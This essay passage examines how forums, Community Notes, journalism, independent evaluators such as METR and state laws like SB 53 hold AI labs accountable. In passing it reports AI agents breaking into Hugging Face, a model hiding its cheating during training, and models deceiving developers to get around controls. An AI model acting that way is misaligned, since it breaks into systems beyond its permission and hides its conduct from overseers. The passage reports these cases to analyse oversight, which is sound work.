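Users of r/changemyview award a delta when an argument changes their mind, which most forums have no way of recording. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compares arguments that won a delta with similar arguments that failed to persuade the same person, using more than two years of the forum's discussions.

The successful replies tended to use different words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in new information or a new perspective. They were also longer on average and more likely to contain hedges such as "it could be the case". People were more likely to change their minds when more challengers joined in, but a single challenger was very unlikely to persuade them after about five rounds of back-and-forth.

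These results suggest that a comment that adds a fact is more persuasive than one that repeats "it's marketing" in stronger terms. But the correlations don't prove that a writer could persuade more people by adding hedges. r/changemyview is also an unusually favorable setting because everyone who posts an opinion there has agreed to consider changing it, unlike someone who calls a lab dishonest on Hacker News.

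A delta also doesn't show that the new belief is true, and even the University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts earned some.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

An ordinary vote count rewards comments that please the largest group. Some fact-checking systems try to avoid this by asking people who usually disagree with each other.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 news articles based on their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The raters worked separately, so earlier votes could not influence them.

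Community Notes, the system X uses to add corrections to posts, applies a similar idea to a live site. Users write notes and other users rate how helpful they are. The software then models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ reflects how generously the user tends to rate. The software infers the user's viewpoint, $f_u$, from their other ratings, and $f_n$ is the note's appeal to one side or the other. If only people with a particular viewpoint rate a note highly, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for those ratings. The last term, $i_n$, is high when people with opposing viewpoints both find the note helpful, and X generally shows a note to everyone only if $i_n$ is above about 0.4.

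Suppose three-quarters of the raters belong to one camp and a quarter to another. A partisan note gets approval from 90 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller one, while a second note gets approval from 70 percent of each. Both notes would have 70 percent support in an ordinary vote, but Community Notes would favor the second.

In a 2024 letter in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97.5 percent of a sample of 205 community notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that once a note appeared, later reposts fell by 46 percent and likes by 44 percent. Late notes had much less effect because most of the sharing had already happened.

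Requiring agreement keeps most notes from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of submitted notes had not reached the public. Some were bad, but others were probably accurate notes on subjects where the two sides could not agree.

A system like this might also look for agreement between the wrong opponents on AI questions. On X, the viewpoints it infers correspond roughly to the political left and right. A note dismissing a lab's warning as marketing could win support from people on both sides who dislike AI companies, and the software would count this as agreement between opponents. A proper test would require approval from both people who worry about catastrophe and people who think the danger is hype.

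### When nobody knows the answer yet

Almost all the experiments on accuracy used questions with known answers. Some safety claims have known answers too, or soon will, such as the labs' promise to adopt newer cryptography by mid-2027. But people may argue for years about whether a lab's work raises the risk of extinction without finding out who is right.

The effects of early votes and page position should apply to both kinds of claim, because they depend on how a site displays comments, not on whether the comments are true. The exact percentages are less likely to hold, since the Reddit and Hacker News data are more than 12 years old and the sites and their users have changed.

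The improvement that Becker, Brackbill and Centola found is less likely to carry over to claims about the distant future, because it depended on accurate people being less willing to change their answers. Someone guessing the number of candies in a jar may have some sense of how good their guess is, but nobody has practice predicting the effects of superintelligence. People may instead hold firm out of loyalty to a camp or because they have defended the same view for years.

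Suppose half a group puts the risk of some disaster at 10 percent and the other half puts it at 50 percent. If both halves have equal influence, the group will settle on 30 percent. If the people with the low estimate are twice as influential because they are harder to persuade, the group will settle on about 23 percent, and if the people with the high estimate are, it will settle on about 37 percent. Researchers can check whether the stubborn half was right if the answer is known, but otherwise nobody can tell whether the group's estimate has improved, even though the group can converge just as smoothly.

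The same problem limits what people can learn from agreement between opponents. Raters of vaccine notes could consult published studies, but opponents judging a claim about an unreleased model may be able to agree only on modest statements, such as that no outsider has tested it yet. A note to that effect would still be more useful than most confident ones.

Even when the truth is unknown, readers can apply the reasoning behind the effective-sample formula by asking where commenters got their information and counting the separate sources instead of the comments. On the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, nearly everything people knew about it came from the two companies' statements and a paper about the test, so a thread with hundreds of comments consisted mostly of interpretations of those three documents.

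## What happens after a forum reaches its verdict?

Forum users can't order a lab to do anything, so their verdict matters only if it reaches someone who can. Journalists usually pass it on to an executive, a regulator or a legislator. Its influence is hard to trace because those people are often reacting to the same event as the forum. If a lab changes a policy a week after an angry thread, the thread may have had nothing to do with it. The evidence is stronger if a decision maker cites the criticism, or if the lab reverses what it was doing in a way that matches the complaint in detail.

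Research on other subjects suggests that social media can influence what journalists consider newsworthy, and that press coverage can change how companies behave. In *Twitter's influence on news judgment* (2020), McGregor and Molyneux found that American journalists who relied on Twitter for their work rated tweets and Associated Press headlines as about equally newsworthy. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2008), Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales found that Russian companies accused of mistreating shareholders were more likely to back down after British and American newspapers covered the case. An investment fund had lobbied reporters about companies in which it already held shares, which helped the researchers separate the effect of coverage from the seriousness of the offense.

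News also drives online discussion. King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times, and people then discussed those subjects more on social media. Press coverage can therefore cause a busy thread as well as result from one. None of these studies is about AI labs, and the evidence on those consists of individual cases.

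### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, three days after two prominent safety researchers left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees were asked to promise never to criticize the company or admit that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were probably worth millions of dollars.

Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. A second Vox article then revealed documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. On May 23, the company released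 most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their vested shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Former staff made the largest contribution, because only people who had received the agreement could reveal its terms. Forum users had a clue from one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had said he left without taking on new obligations, but they couldn't read what the others had signed. Vox backed up what former staff knew with documents that OpenAI could not deny, and its second article made Altman's explanation harder to accept.

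Online pressure is the least certain of the causes. Altman apologized on X within a day, so he evidently cared about the reaction there. But Bloomberg also reported that employees were raising concerns, and their own shares were at stake. OpenAI might have backed down for their sake even if nobody outside the company had complained.

LessWrong users were more useful after the verdict. In *openai fallout*, a commenter noticed that OpenAI had not said it was releasing every former employee. The company could have left out its best-known critics and still been reported as releasing people, and anyone left out would have been forbidden to say so. A former employee's silence was therefore no evidence of release, but a public statement that OpenAI had released them was good evidence. A forum can collect such statements long after news coverage ends.

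### Amodei's answer to Coxon

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for slower AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that industry leaders reached their consensus "after" the resignation, a word that describes only the timing. The Wall Street Journal's article appeared before Coxon posted, so the news coverage did not simply follow the thread.

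Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and how many people read it, but it probably didn't change what he proposed. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. He doesn't list the resignation as a reason. More than 1,100 lab employees had already asked for pacing in July, and a plan to put outside evaluators inside the company would have been hard to draw up in four days.

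The effect on Altman is much clearer. He called Amodei's plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, so we know what he was responding to. In Congress, Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI, but paddo pointed out that he had started it before the thread, so the bill was not a result of Coxon's warning.

In September, paddo argued that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. Coxon also objected to a private company making such decisions, but Anthropic was still setting its own pace.

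Amodei's follow-up essay on November 30 weakens the claim that nothing changed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. If a lab leads its rivals by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

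Outsiders don't know when Anthropic originally planned to start, so they can't tell whether it gave up the full six weeks or would have needed some of that time anyway. The 14-day promise depends on which models Anthropic thinks advance the frontier. Evaluators with access to its schedules could check both.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does not answer Coxon's objection to the race itself. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, which are still inadequate.

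### Sacks and regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

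Investors and open-model advocates had been making this accusation online for years. Sacks was an investor and podcaster himself, so he could have picked it up from other people's posts or reached it on his own. When an official repeats an accusation, more people have to take notice, but the evidence for it doesn't change.

The accusation probably didn't cause the administration's policy. Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI earlier in 2025, and Amodei had publicly opposed them. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order came after Sacks's post, but it continued a fight that had begun months before the post.

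Amodei answered Sacks a week later. He pointed out that California's new safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is good evidence against the charge, because anyone can read it in the law and a company trying to shut out startups would have little reason to want it. The point about customers is weaker, because a lab can profit from startups that build on its models while hoping to keep out the few that might compete with it.

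A year later, a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked, which gave critics something more specific to examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei said that a federal law should mostly be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

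This matches what Amodei had said in 2025, though it may also look like a concession to critics of the draft. The draft itself seems out of character. Readers can settle the matter by checking whether Anthropic supports or opposes the next federal bill that would override state safety laws.

### The demand for independent tests

The argument over Claude Mythos reached governments unusually quickly. *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes urgent discussions within days among the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British authorities. In the United States, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks. These officials took the warning seriously even while Yann LeCun was dismissing the reaction as "drama" and many forum users were calling the announcement marketing.

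Stephenson Harwood says governments thought they needed independent verification, but it doesn't say the public disagreement was the reason. The dispute surely gave the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos a larger audience, but the institute would probably have tested the model even if everyone had believed Anthropic. It had been running the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023 and had early access to the model.

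On April 17, Schneier and Lie (2026) pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had described Mythos's successes but not how often it mistook sound code for vulnerable code. Without that rate, readers couldn't tell how much skilled human work the model would save. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil-society researchers. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to one company deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first.

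Five weeks later, Anthropic reported what share of the suspected flaws its reviewers had confirmed. Schneier and Lie had asked for something close to this, but the essay may not have prompted the report, because Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish good results.

One online finding clearly spread, because Schneier and Lie cited it in an essay published in The Globe and Mail, a national Canadian newspaper. They wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but left out that AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. Readers who had never visited Hacker News therefore got the same incomplete comparison that had misled people there.

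One commenter on the essay suggested a rule like truth in advertising, under which a company that publishes selectively would share responsibility for the false impressions this creates. Another complained that the essay ignored the danger of wider access, since professors would share the model with their students. Publishing error rates avoids that danger, because readers can judge the model's performance without having access to it.

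### Evaluators inside the company

A lab can also let outsiders see what it won't publish. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Amodei's promise that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require METR to remove some sensitive material.

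In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry for a company that wants to slow the race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it had left out, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

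METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below 2 and leaned toward thinking even that was too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly be more than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

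The public report was accurately worded but hid the uncertainty. This matters because Anthropic used the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Forum users could not have learned this from the public report.

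In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had predicted that the arrangement would fail. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

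In its November findings, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. An evaluator protecting its friends could easily have avoided doing either. But METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator that can compel the bank to act.

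### Does criticism make labs say less?

In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted an admission in Amodei's September essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If every admission brings ridicule, a lab may omit more.

A model from accounting research, which Verrecchia introduced in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), shows when that would happen. In a simple version, each lab has a safety record worth $x$, and values from 0 to 1 are equally common. A lab can publish its record at a cost of $c$ or say nothing. Readers believe what labs publish, and assume that a silent lab has the average record of all the silent ones. Labs with records below some level $x^*$ will stay silent, and their average is $x^*/2$. A lab exactly at that level gains equally from either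 choice, so

$$x^* - c = \frac{x^*}{2}, \qquad x^* = 2c$$

If publishing costs nothing, every lab publishes, because readers would assume the worst about any that didn't. At a cost of 0.1, the 20 percent of labs with the worst records don't publish. At 0.3, 60 percent don't publish, including some with better-than-average records, and at 0.5 no lab does.

Criticism of a bad record doesn't add to $c$, because $x$ already includes it. Criticism adds to $c$ when readers treat good and bad reports alike, for example by calling both marketing. Publishing can also hurt a lab by helping its competitors or people who might sue, since a published warning can help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger. The model also depends on readers being able to trust what labs publish, which is another reason to want auditors.

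A candid lab has little public trust to draw on. In a Pew Research Center report published in 2025, about six in ten Americans said they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A Morning Consult poll the next year found similarly little faith in the companies' sincerity.

So far, labs have kept speaking publicly about safety problems despite the reaction on forums. In 2026 OpenAI described its agents' break-ins, Google published a training run in which a model hid its cheating, and Amodei told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. But any such list would omit problems that labs kept to themselves for fear of the reaction.

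Employees may be easier to discourage than companies. Within days of resigning, Coxon faced accusations about his publicity, his funding and how long he had really worked at Anthropic. People who called Hubinger insincere for staying also gave other worried employees a reason to keep their estimates to themselves. Neither man was silenced, but if a colleague saw how they were treated and decided not to post, there would be no record of that decision.

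Attention to individuals can also distract readers from the substance of a dispute. They can spend an evening on whether Coxon joined Anthropic in May or July and learn almost nothing about Anthropic's safeguards. Similarly, Sacks's charge led people to debate Anthropic's motives for supporting California's law when they could have debated whether the law would work.

The worst harm would come from people ignoring a true warning. Banks and governments acted on the Mythos announcement despite the ridicule, which is reassuring. But they have their own experts and can ask Anthropic for a private briefing, unlike an administrator at a small company who gets security news from Hacker News.

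### Giving readers something to check

State laws now require AI developers to publish some of the information that forums have lacked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model.

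The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The publicity would probably hurt a lab more than the fine, and forums can help generate it by comparing each version of a framework with the last.

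California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state publishes only anonymous summaries, so readers won't see the individual reports. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so whether such an incident qualifies could depend on how a lawyer describes the agents' behavior. A deadline also doesn't help until the lab notices the incident, and OpenAI didn't notice for days.

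New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

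Audits could fill the largest gap in what forums can check, because an auditor can examine whether a lab follows its published framework. Their usefulness to the public will depend on how much evidence labs can remove. METR's practice of describing what it had to leave out would be a good minimum. Labs could also make their voluntary promises easier to judge by giving a date and naming who decides whether they have kept them. For instance, Anthropic could let METR decide which models advance the frontier and publish the start and end of each 14-day wait.

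The whistleblower protections in these laws might have mattered most to Coxon, but California's probably would not have covered the thread. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and Coxon worked on pretraining. It covers what those employees tell the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not what they post on X. An employee who wants to warn the public directly may therefore still be restricted by their exit agreement.
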